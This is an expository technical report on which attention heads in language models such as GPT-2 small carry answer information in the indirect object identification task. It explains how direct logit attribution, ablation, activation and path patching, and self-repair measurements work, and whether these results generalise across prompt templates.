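# Which attention heads in language models carry answer information, and whether they generalise across prompts

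## What does it mean for an attention head to carry an answer?

An attention head is a small unit inside a language model that moves information from earlier words in a text to the position where the model computes the next one. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is still a standard test case in this area, has 144 of them. When it completes a sentence about two people with the right name, a few of those heads make most of the direct contribution to the model's score for that name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what a trained network computes by examining its parts, have identified such heads for several simple tasks. But they usually use sentences that follow a fixed pattern, and it is much less clear whether the same heads do the same job when the sentence is reworded.

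### From tokens to logits

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The MLP block multiplies a vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In a head's name, such as "9.9", the first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from zero.

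*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP blocks as processing information within one token position and attention as moving it between positions. So if "Mary" appears near the start of a sentence and the model has to produce it again at the end, at least one head must have carried something about that word across. This is the basic reason to study heads, though MLP blocks may do essential work before or after the move.

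A layer adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream, which is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the previous layers. A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. What it writes stays available to every later component unless something cancels it.

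At the last position, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the multiplication is linear, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as a sum of contributions from every head, every MLP block and the embedding. But GPT-2 small rescales the final vector before the unembedding, by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the sum is exact only if we hold that scale fixed.

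### Where a head reads and what it writes

The output of a single head at position t is itself a sum, with one term for each token position j up to and including t:

hₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ · O vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value vector, which the head computes by multiplying the residual stream at position j by its value matrix. This reduces the stream to a small number of dimensions, often 64 or 128, and the output matrix O expands the result back to full width. The attention weight aₜⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much position j contributes to the head's output at position t. The weights for each t add up to 1.

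The head calculates the weights separately. It multiplies the stream at position t by one matrix to get a query and the stream at each position j by another to get a key. It takes the dot product of the query and each key, divides it by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies softmax across all the positions. Each weight therefore depends on the scores at all the positions, so the weight on "Mary" can rise because the score for "Mary" went up or because the score for "John" went down.

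Elhage and colleagues separate the two calculations. The query-key part determines where the head reads, and the output-value part determines what it writes given that it has read there. They imagine running a model once, recording every attention weight, and then running it again with those weights frozen. In the attention-only models they studied, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from the choice of where to read.

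Attention weights on their own are a poor guide to which head supplies an answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "Yuki", where the relevant passage of the context mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower", but its output has almost no component in the direction that raises the logit of "Yuki". Another head puts a weight of 0.08 there and adds 1.3 to that logit, so ranking heads by attention would pick the wrong one. In this report, an answer-carrying head is one whose output moves information that the model uses to produce the correct answer, regardless of its attention weights.

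The opposite mistake is to look only at what a head writes. Kamath and colleagues discuss a prompt in which the narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally and the text breaks off after a second "Aunt". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Their earlier method, which treated attention weights as given, correctly returned a strong link from "Sally" in the prompt to "Sally" in the output, but it didn't explain why the heads read from that word and no other. When they broke the attention scores into parts, they found at least two influences, one favouring names in general and another favouring names of aunts and uncles. Earlier components had written the relevant information into both the query and key positions. Rewording the prompt could change that information and still leave the head reading from the right word.

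### The running example and the logit difference

Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people. A typical one is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). John is the subject (S), and his name occurs twice, at positions called S1 and S2. To find the answer, it is enough to collect the names, discard the one that repeats, and output the other.

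To score the model, Wang and colleagues subtract the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a difference of 3.56 means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, far below the 99.3% figure, because most of the remaining probability goes to words other than the two names. For example, "gave a drink to" could also continue with "the" or "his". The logit difference ignores these other words. If a head raises the logits of all names equally, its effects on "Mary" and "John" cancel, and the head scores zero. This is useful for studying how the model picks between two names, but the measure misses heads that help the model produce a name in the first place.

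### Circuits and how to score them

Since every component can use the output of any earlier component, a model can be drawn as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one feeds another. A circuit is a subset of that graph claimed to perform a given task. Some papers list only a circuit's nodes, while others, including *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, also count the edges.

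The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit, that is, to overwrite those components' outputs with something uninformative, and to see how much of the behaviour survives. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Two formulas are common. The simpler one divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's:

faithfulness = m(circuit) / m(model)

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports a logit difference of 3.119 for the IOI circuit and 3.484 for the whole of GPT-2 small. The ratio of the two gives a faithfulness of 0.895. Wang and colleagues had reported the gap instead, with the circuit 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which is 87% of the model's value.

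The other formula, which Mueller and colleagues use, first subtracts the score of the model with every component ablated, written m(∅):

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(model) − m(∅))

Now 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 still means that it matches the intact one. The result also depends on the type of ablation. In an invented example, the model scores 3.5 and the circuit 3.1, so the simple ratio is 0.89. If the ablation inserts activations from a prompt with the two names swapped, the fully ablated model might prefer the wrong name and score −3.5, and the second formula gives 6.6/7, or 0.94. If the ablation instead leaves enough information for a score of 1.5, the same circuit gets 1.6/2, or 0.80.

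Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit scores substantially higher if one divides the circuit's score by the model's on each prompt and then averages the ratios. Wang and colleagues had averaged the scores before dividing. Suppose that the model scores 4 and 0.5 on two hypothetical prompts, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 0.89. Dividing first gives 0.75 and 2, with a mean of 1.38. The second ratio is large because the model barely prefers one name over the other on that prompt, which makes the denominator small.

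Neither formula keeps the score between 0 and 1. A circuit can score above 1 by outperforming the full model, for instance when the ablation removes components that push against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues complain that the literature conflates two purposes, which affect how such a score should be read. Someone looking for the parts that help with a task may welcome a score of 1.3, but someone who wants to explain what the model does should count it as an error of 0.3, the same as for a score of 0.7.

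*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead compares the full probability distributions of the model and the circuit, with an ideal score of 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs the baseline-subtracted formula with the reverse test, completeness, which ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If the behaviour survives, the circuit leaves out components that can produce it.

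Researchers mostly compare circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of members two circuits share divided by the number of distinct members across both. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The score can be fairly low even when circuits overlap heavily. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 70 have 130 distinct edges, so they score about 0.54, although each contains 70% of the other. A 50-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 100-edge one scores 0.5. Small circuits overlap very little by chance, and two random selections of 5% of a model's edges would score about 0.03. A Jaccard index of 0.54 is therefore far above chance but well below 1, and it cannot by itself settle whether two circuits work in the same way.

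### Prompt, template and task

A prompt is one particular text, such as the sentence about Mary and John. A template is a text with slots for the names, the place and the object, and one template yields thousands of prompts. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, each of which can take the names in either order. The example above has the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, and Mary as the answer). Swapping the first two names gives BABA, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) calls the name order the high-level template and the surrounding wording the low-level template. The distinction is useful because a change in only one of them may affect a model.

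A task is harder to define because, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, it is a human concept that researchers make concrete by choosing a dataset. People see "name the recipient" as one task however it is phrased, but a network may use different components for different phrasings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) goes further and argues that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the possible templates are practically unlimited. That conclusion seems to also require that new templates keep adding new components, which only experiments can establish.

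*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) distinguishes consistency, meaning that the same parts recur across examples of a task, from specificity, meaning that those parts differ from the ones other tasks use. A head that matters for every prompt of every kind is consistent but not specific, so we learn little from it about how the model finds the indirect object.

### Four things "the head generalises" can mean

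The weakest claim is that the same head matters across prompts. When researchers ablate it on prompts from several templates, the model's answers get worse each time. This result is only about which nodes matter, and doesn't show what the head does in each case.

A stronger claim is that the same connections matter, meaning that the head takes its input from the same earlier components and feeds the same later ones. Nainani and colleagues show that a circuit can keep the same components while a few of the connections differ. When they added a clause that repeats Mary's name, the new circuit contained every node of the original IOI circuit, but the edge overlap was 92%.

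The signals a head receives can also differ between prompts. An edge shows that one component feeds another, but not what information passes between them. Franco and colleagues trace the signals themselves, which they define as the specific directions in the residual stream that cause a head to attend where it does. They studied head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, which copies the name to the output, and found that its input signals at the same token differed markedly between ABBA and BABA prompts, even though it reached the right name in both.

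Finally, the head's output might have the same effect when moved to another prompt. To test this, researchers record the vector that a head writes on one prompt, insert it into a run on another, and check whether the answer changes as it should. Success depends on what the vector encodes. A vector that directly raises the logit of "Mary" should do so in almost any sentence. But Wang and colleagues found that some IOI heads pass on both a name and its position, and the position helps only if the names in the new sentence are in the same places.

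Only some of these claims imply others. The same connections imply the same heads, since a list of connections specifies the heads at their ends. But a head can receive quite different signals on two templates and write nearly the same vector on both, so its output would transfer well between prompts whose circuits look rather different.

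## How much does each head add to the answer, and from which token?

To compare a head's contribution on two prompts, researchers first need to measure how much it adds to the answer on each. The simplest method is direct logit attribution, which takes one ordinary run of the model and some arithmetic, because the final residual stream is a sum that includes each head's output.

### Splitting the answer between heads

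Write r for the residual stream at the last position, after the last layer. Leaving out constant bias terms, it is the embedding e plus the outputs of all the heads (hᵢ) and all the MLP blocks (mₗ):

r = e + Σᵢ hᵢ + Σₗ mₗ

The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Subtracting the vector for "John" from the vector for "Mary" gives a direction d, and the dot product of d with the normalised final stream is the logit difference. If normalisation only divided the stream by a number σ, the logit difference would split into one term per component:

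logit difference = (d · e)/σ + Σᵢ (d · hᵢ)/σ + Σₗ (d · mₗ)/σ

The term (d · hᵢ)/σ is the direct logit attribution of head i. It is positive if the head's output directly raises the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John", negative if it lowers it, and zero if it does neither.

GPT-2's final normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, handles these steps separately. The subtraction and the gain are linear, so the library builds them into the model's weights beforehand. The bias adds the same amount on every prompt, and raises the logit for "John" by 1 more than the logit for "Mary". The tutorial uses each sentence twice, once with each name as the answer, so this difference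 cancels out. For the division, the tutorial records the standard deviation during the run and divides every component by that same number.

GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.552 on eight IOI prompts. Projecting the final stream onto d gave the same value, which confirms the arithmetic. Only a few of the 144 heads had large scores. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 pushed the output strongly towards the right name, while 10.7 and 11.10 pushed it strongly towards the wrong one.

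Freezing the standard deviation introduces an error, because removing a head's output from the final stream would change the standard deviation and therefore the share of every other component. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for each head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. They compared the frozen score with the result of subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The average gap was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). When they fine-tuned a copy of the model in which LayerNorm divides by a fixed number, the error fell to zero. A copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm left in place had an error of 58%, so the extra training doesn't explain the improvement.

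The problem is probably milder for IOI. The error equals the combined score of everything except the head, multiplied by the change in 1/σ. Baroni and colleagues scored the logit of a single correct token, which can be large. In one of the TransformerLens examples, the logit of "Mary" is 18.09 but the logit difference is 2.74, so a 2% change in scale would move the logit by about 0.36 and the difference by about 0.05.

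σ also can't change the order of the frozen scores on a single prompt, because all the heads share it. Gema and colleagues therefore leave the normalisation out of their score and treat the result as an approximation. Leaving it out matters more when scores are averaged over several prompts, because a prompt with a small σ then counts for less than it should.

### Splitting a head's share between source tokens

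A head's output is itself a sum over the earlier positions it reads from, so the same projection can go one level deeper. The contribution of source token j is:

contribution of j = aₜⱼ × (d · O vⱼ)/σ

The first factor is the attention weight, and the second is how far the head's write from that token points towards the answer. Suppose that an invented head reads from three words, with the projections already divided by σ:

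| Source token | Attention weight | Projection onto Mary minus John | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| "John" | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| "store" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 2.6 |

The head adds 2.6 to the logit difference, nearly all of it by copying "Mary". Reading from "John" slightly reduces the difference because it raises the logit of the wrong name. If the weights on the two names were swapped, the head would add only 0.8 − 0.7, or 0.1, even though what it writes from each name before weighting would be the same.

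A head with a small attention weight can contribute more than a head with a large one. In the "Yuki" illustration from the previous section, the head with the smaller weight contributes 1.3 from a weight of 0.08, which implies a projection of about 16. The other head's projection is close to zero. Gema and colleagues chose these numbers to show typical sizes and did not measure them on a particular prompt, but the point follows from the formula. They also prove that, in the special case where a head's projection is the same at every source position, its contributions are proportional to its attention weights.

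Small contributions can add up in a long text. In another of their illustrative examples, the 12 tokens of the relevant passage contribute 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. The passage contributes about 20 times as much per token, but a head's total would mostly reflect irrelevant text, so they rank heads by comparing the passage with an equal length of other text.

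Strictly speaking, a per-token contribution is a contribution from that token's position. By the middle layers, the residual stream there may hold a lot of information that earlier heads brought from other positions. TransformerLens gives the example of a full stop, where the model may have stored a summary of the whole sentence. A large contribution from "Mary" therefore shows that the head read something useful at that position, which may not have been the name itself.

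### What the direct path leaves out

Direct logit attribution counts only what a head writes directly to the output. Suppose that without an earlier head, the invented head's attention weights on "Mary" and "John" would swap. The earlier head then accounts for 2.5 logits, the difference between 2.6 and 0.1. But its output affects only where the later head attends, so its direct score can be zero, and the method attributes the whole effect to the later head. GPT-2 small has heads of this kind in the IOI task, and a ranking by direct score would miss them.

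The score also leaves out what a head contributes through MLP blocks. A head's output may not point towards the answer until a later MLP block transforms it. Both omissions should favour late layers, since a head near the output has few later components to work through. Gema and colleagues found their highest scores late in most models. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, the ten highest scores were all in layers 29 to 34. In Gemma-3-12B, however, they ranged from layer 0 to layer 47, the last one.

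To check whether the measure produced this pattern, they also ranked heads by activation patching, which lets an inserted output pass through all the later layers. The top ten heads again sat mostly in the upper layers, so the pattern seems at least partly real. But the two methods agreed on only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. I would trust a direct score much more to show roughly where answer-carrying heads are than to identify which individual heads matter.

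Direct scores can also overstate how much the model would lose if a component were removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts about facts and compared each layer's direct contribution with the effect of replacing its output. They expected the effect of replacement to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because replacement also deprives later layers of that output. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In the examples they examined, a later attention layer contributed more when they disabled an earlier one.

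*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits. Removing the head lowers the answer's logit by only 0.2, which means that other components made up about 0.3. The direct effect still correctly measures what the head added on that run, although the model could have produced most of it without the head.

### A head that scored well and did nothing

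The direct score was badly misleading in at least one published case. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) follows the output of head 0.2 through the residual stream of a small four-layer model. The output stayed almost intact until layer 2, where six of the eight heads wrote roughly its negative and removed about 90% of it. When Janiak and colleagues hid head 0.2's output from the value inputs of those six heads, 91% of it was still present after the layer's attention step, compared with 12% in a normal run. So the six heads were responding to head 0.2's output, rather than cancelling it by coincidence.

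Direct attribution gives head 0.2 full credit for its output and attributes the removal of that output to other heads. Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose output direction lines up with what head 0.2 writes, and built four prompts on which the model correctly predicts one of them. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", with the answer "bottom". Head 0.2 had a substantial direct score on each prompt. They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times. Its score hardly changed, while the scores of four other high-scoring heads changed drastically. Head 0.2 was writing much the same thing whatever the text said, so it can't have been using the prompt to work out "bottom".

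This example covers one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues picked the prompts to make the method fail. But it matters for any comparison between templates. If the correct and wrong answers stay the same, a head that always writes the same vector will have a very stable score across rewordings, and it could easily be mistaken for a head that generalises. Swapping the answers reveals the difference, because a constant push towards "Mary" lowers the head's score whenever "John" is correct. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different answers and checking the result with activation patching.

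Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) take both precautions in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They changed how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and scored each head by how much its direct attribution changed, which cancels any constant output. They used this ranking only to choose which heads to test. In Pythia-410M, an open model with 384 heads, they kept the top 192, narrowed those to 48 by testing them one at a time, and then searched for sets of up to 12 by intervening on several heads together. They warn that the direct scores of the heads in a set may not add up to the set's true effect, because later components can respond non-linearly. Keeping half the heads could still drop a head that affects the answer only through other heads.

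### Correcting for the later layers

The logit lens, a close relative of direct attribution, applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer. Both methods assume that the model already stores information in the form it will have at the output, which is doubtful in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically favours some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network.

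The tuned lens is meant to fix this. At each layer, it multiplies the stream by a learned matrix Aₗ and adds a learned constant vector, both trained so that the result predicts the model's final output as well as possible. Gema and colleagues applied this to single heads by replacing d · O vⱼ with d · Aₗ O vⱼ. This can account for later steps that act roughly linearly, but not for what MLP blocks do.

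In Gemma-3-27B, the correction didn't clearly improve the ranking. The corrected scores still peaked between layers 35 and 60, and only two new heads from an early layer appeared, 11.26 and 11.27. Disabling the top-ranked heads did more damage with the corrected ranking than with the original when many heads were disabled, but less when few were.

A more basic objection is that the tuned lens learns correlations. If a direction in layer 11 tends to occur before a certain answer, the lens can map that direction to the answer even if no later component uses the direction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports the related criticism that, on problems with unwritten intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer.

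The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the learned translation with a measured one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the method calculates how a small change to the stream at layer l would change the final stream, then averages the resulting matrix Jₗ over many prompts and positions. The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ is the identity matrix. One could score a head the same way, as d · Jₗ hᵢ, which might capture some of a steering head's contribution that the logit lens misses. However, averaging makes the score less suitable for comparing prompts, because a head's effect on later attention can differ between sentences. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a refinement that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages within each, which should preserve more of these differences.

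### Deleting a token instead

A different way to find where an answer came from is to delete a word from the prompt and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. This captures the word's total effect, through all heads and MLP blocks, but doesn't show which head was responsible.

The two measures can disagree even for a single head. If we delete "store" from the invented example and keep the other attention scores the same, softmax splits its weight of 0.1 between the two names in proportion to their existing weights. Those weights become about 0.78 and 0.22, and the head's total rises by 0.29, from 2.6 to 2.89, even though "store" contributes 0. Deleting "Mary" lowers the total by 3.27, to −0.67, which is more than its contribution of 2.8.

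Deletion is expensive, because every deletion needs another run of the model. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, train a simple formula to predict its effects from attention weights that the model computes anyway. Their method, AT2, gives each head one coefficient θ, and scores a source s as:

score of s = Σ θₕ × (attention of head h to s), summed over all heads

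A source can be a token or a whole sentence. The attention to it is summed over its tokens and averaged over the words of the answer. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples. For each one, they masked about half of the source tokens at random, recorded the probability of the original answer, and repeated this 32 times. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the predicted effects correlated as closely as possible with the real ones. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model.

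The tests of AT2 covered three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, with 400 examples from each dataset. One test deleted the five highest-scoring sources and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability. Another deleted random sets of sources and checked whether the scores ranked the effects correctly. On both, AT2 consistently beat a plain average of attention over all heads and a gradient-based score. It performed about as well as using a substantial number of deletions to fit a separate formula to each example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly.

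AT2 took less than half the time of one extra run of the model. On 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the model's answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by 32 deletions per question.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues got similar results whether they trained the coefficients on the task in question or on a general collection of instructions. This suggests that the heads whose attention predicts influence are much the same across quite different prompts, which mildly supports the idea that heads generalise. It is weak evidence about answer-carrying heads, though, because AT2 doesn't use what a head writes. In effect, it replaces each token's projection with one fixed number per head. For the invented head, it would give "Mary", "John" and "store" scores in the ratio 7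 to 2 to 1, which wouldn't show that reading from "John" counts against the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that attention alone can't separate words that support one answer from words that support another. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it will probably attend to words relevant to both. Attention also misses interactions, such as two words that matter only together. A large coefficient therefore means that a head's attention predicts influence well, whether or not its output supplies the answer. These heads were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini and spread fairly evenly in the other two models. None of the three had the late-layer clustering that is common with direct scores.

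## What does removing or replacing a head show?

A direct score doesn't show how well the model would have done without the head. To find out, researchers run the model, overwrite the head's output, let all the later layers recompute, and measure how the answer changes. McGrath and colleagues call this change the total effect. The size of the effect depends on what replaces the head's output.

### Zeros, averages and other prompts

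Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros to test how well the model does without that output. The invented head from the previous section adds 2.6 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", so zeroing it lowers the difference by 2.6 if no later component changes its output in response.

However, zero isn't a neutral value. A head may write much the same vector on every prompt, and later components may rely on that vector as a constant. Wang and colleagues suggest this as one reason their zero-ablation results in GPT-2 small were noisy. Zeroing the head removes the constant along with any information about the names, and gives later layers an input they may never have received in training.

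Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps the part of the output that is constant across the set and removes the part that varies. If the invented head's average output contributes 0.4, mean ablation removes the remaining 2.2. It therefore measures only how much the head's response to this particular prompt contributed.

It matters which sentences are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Ordinary IOI sentences always repeat a name, so averaging over them would have kept the information that a name occurs twice, which helps to solve the task. The researchers also averaged within each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. The average still blends the outputs for many different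 names, and probably no single sentence would produce it.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output from another prompt, so the inserted vector is one the head does produce. But no prompt may produce that vector together with the model's other activations, since the head's output might carry information about Gary while the rest of the model processes Mary and John. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda warn that models may behave erratically in such states because they weren't trained on them. The result also depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. McGrath and colleagues used outputs from 15 other prompts for each ablation. These brought the layer's direct contribution to about zero on average, but individual replacements varied a lot.

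### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching is a more controlled version, in which researchers choose a second prompt that differs from the first in a known way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components deal with the landmark, while inserting activations from an Italian version shows where the model stores which language the prompt is in.

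Comparing two prompts doesn't reveal components that do the same thing on both. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't reveal the components that establish that the answer is a country, even if the model can't answer without them.

Researchers can patch in either direction. Noising inserts an activation from the altered ("corrupted") prompt into a run on the original ("clean") one. If the model then stops giving the right answer, the clean activation was necessary. Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If this restores the right answer, that activation was sufficient.

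Heimersheim and Nanda use two hypothetical circuits to show why noising (corrupting a head) and denoising (restoring one) can give different results. In the first, a component needs correct input from both head A and head B. Corrupting either head breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't repair it, so denoising tends to miss heads that work only in combination. In the second, correct input from either head is enough. Restoring one head repairs the answer, but corrupting only one has no effect, so noising tends to miss heads that duplicate each other.

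They also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron fully recovers "Prize", because its clean activation already includes the information the head copied. Similarly, an attention head that restores an answer may only be passing on a result that earlier components computed.

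In both directions, one component's output comes from a different prompt than the rest of the run. This mismatch is usually milder than with zeros or averages, because the two prompts have so much in common.

### Changing one connection

Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component at once, while path patching changes it for only one. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, this lets path patching distinguish two cases that ordinary patching can't. Component A might affect the output only through component B, or it might affect the output directly while B amplifies or partly cancels its signal.

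Wang and colleagues introduced the technique for IOI. They first ran the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name counterpart. They then chose a sender, such as an early head, and a receiver, such as the query of a later head. They recomputed the receiver's input using the sender's output from the three-name sentence and held all other heads at their original outputs, so the change could travel only through the residual stream and MLP blocks. They let everything after the receiver run normally and measured the logit difference.

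This measures a head's effect on where later heads attend, which direct attribution misses. The earlier head keeps the invented head's attention on "Mary". Patching its path to the invented head's query would show the drop of 2.5, but patching its path straight to the logits would change nothing.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, this gives:

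y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In a normal run, all four copies of x are the same. To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, one changes only x₃. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter, and all other paths receive a different prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change.

One test of this method used induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, for instance by completing "N" as "Nathan" when that name appeared earlier. Even in a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the paths in the usual simple explanation accounted for only 28.2% of these heads' effect on prediction error. Adding paths through more of the first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%.

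This precision makes the run less realistic, because two components that normally read the same residual stream now receive different versions of it, which no prompt could cause. The number of paths also grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues say testing every path is often impractical.

### Self-repair

Mean-ablating the invented head reduces its direct effect on the answer's score by 2.2. If later heads then add 1.5 more than usual, the score drops by only 0.7. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the answer's score minus the change in the head's direct effect, which here is −0.7 − (−2.2) = 1.5.

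The effect first appeared in IOI, where backup heads take over copying names when the main heads are missing. McGrath and colleagues then measured it for whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts, in the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. They replaced each layer's output and added up the changes in the direct contributions of all later layers. When the replaced layer was near the middle of the model, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss.

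Some of this compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which often lower the logit of the model's leading answer and lower it less once the support for that answer is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the answer and a later MLP block subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the answer loses only 0.3. A backup component that supplied 0.7 would produce the same measured drop, but in this case no other component has taken over the head's function.

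Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and very uneven. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even improved the prediction.

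The final normalisation was part of the cause. Removing a head usually shrinks the final residual stream, so dividing by the stream's size then amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 18, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the amplification is 2%. The new logit is 17.5 × 1.02, or 17.85, a drop of 0.15 rather than 0.5. On tokens where a head mattered most, this effect alone offset around 30% of the head's direct contribution on average, by a rough estimate. Like the error from freezing the scale, this effect should be much smaller for a logit difference.

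Zero ablation distorts this scale the most. Ablating one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, shrank the residual stream on every selected token with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resample ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

The neurons responsible for repair also change from prompt to prompt. For another head in the same model, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. This complicates comparisons between templates, because a head could do the same work in two sentences and still produce different ablation results if the model repairs the damage better in one of them.

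*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in IOI to two heads that oppose the right answer, 10.7 and 11.10. The self-repair was measured after removing the three main heads that copy the name.

More recent work suggests that layers often correct one another even without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions of neighbouring layers' outputs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output, mainly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated.

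Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output up and down. As that output grew, the next layer wrote more strongly in the opposite direction, and as it shrank, the next layer did so less strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer could write in the same direction as the missing output. Some self-repair may therefore be a by-product of this routine correction, although they caution that it may have a separate cause. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so this correction can't explain the original IOI result.

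### One head at a time, or several together

Self-repair is one reason why single-head and group ablations disagree. Suppose that the 1.5 logits of compensation all come from one backup head, which normally adds 0.3 and rises to 1.8 when the invented head is missing:

| Heads removed | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Invented head | 0.7 |
| Backup head | 0.3 |
| Both | 2.5 |

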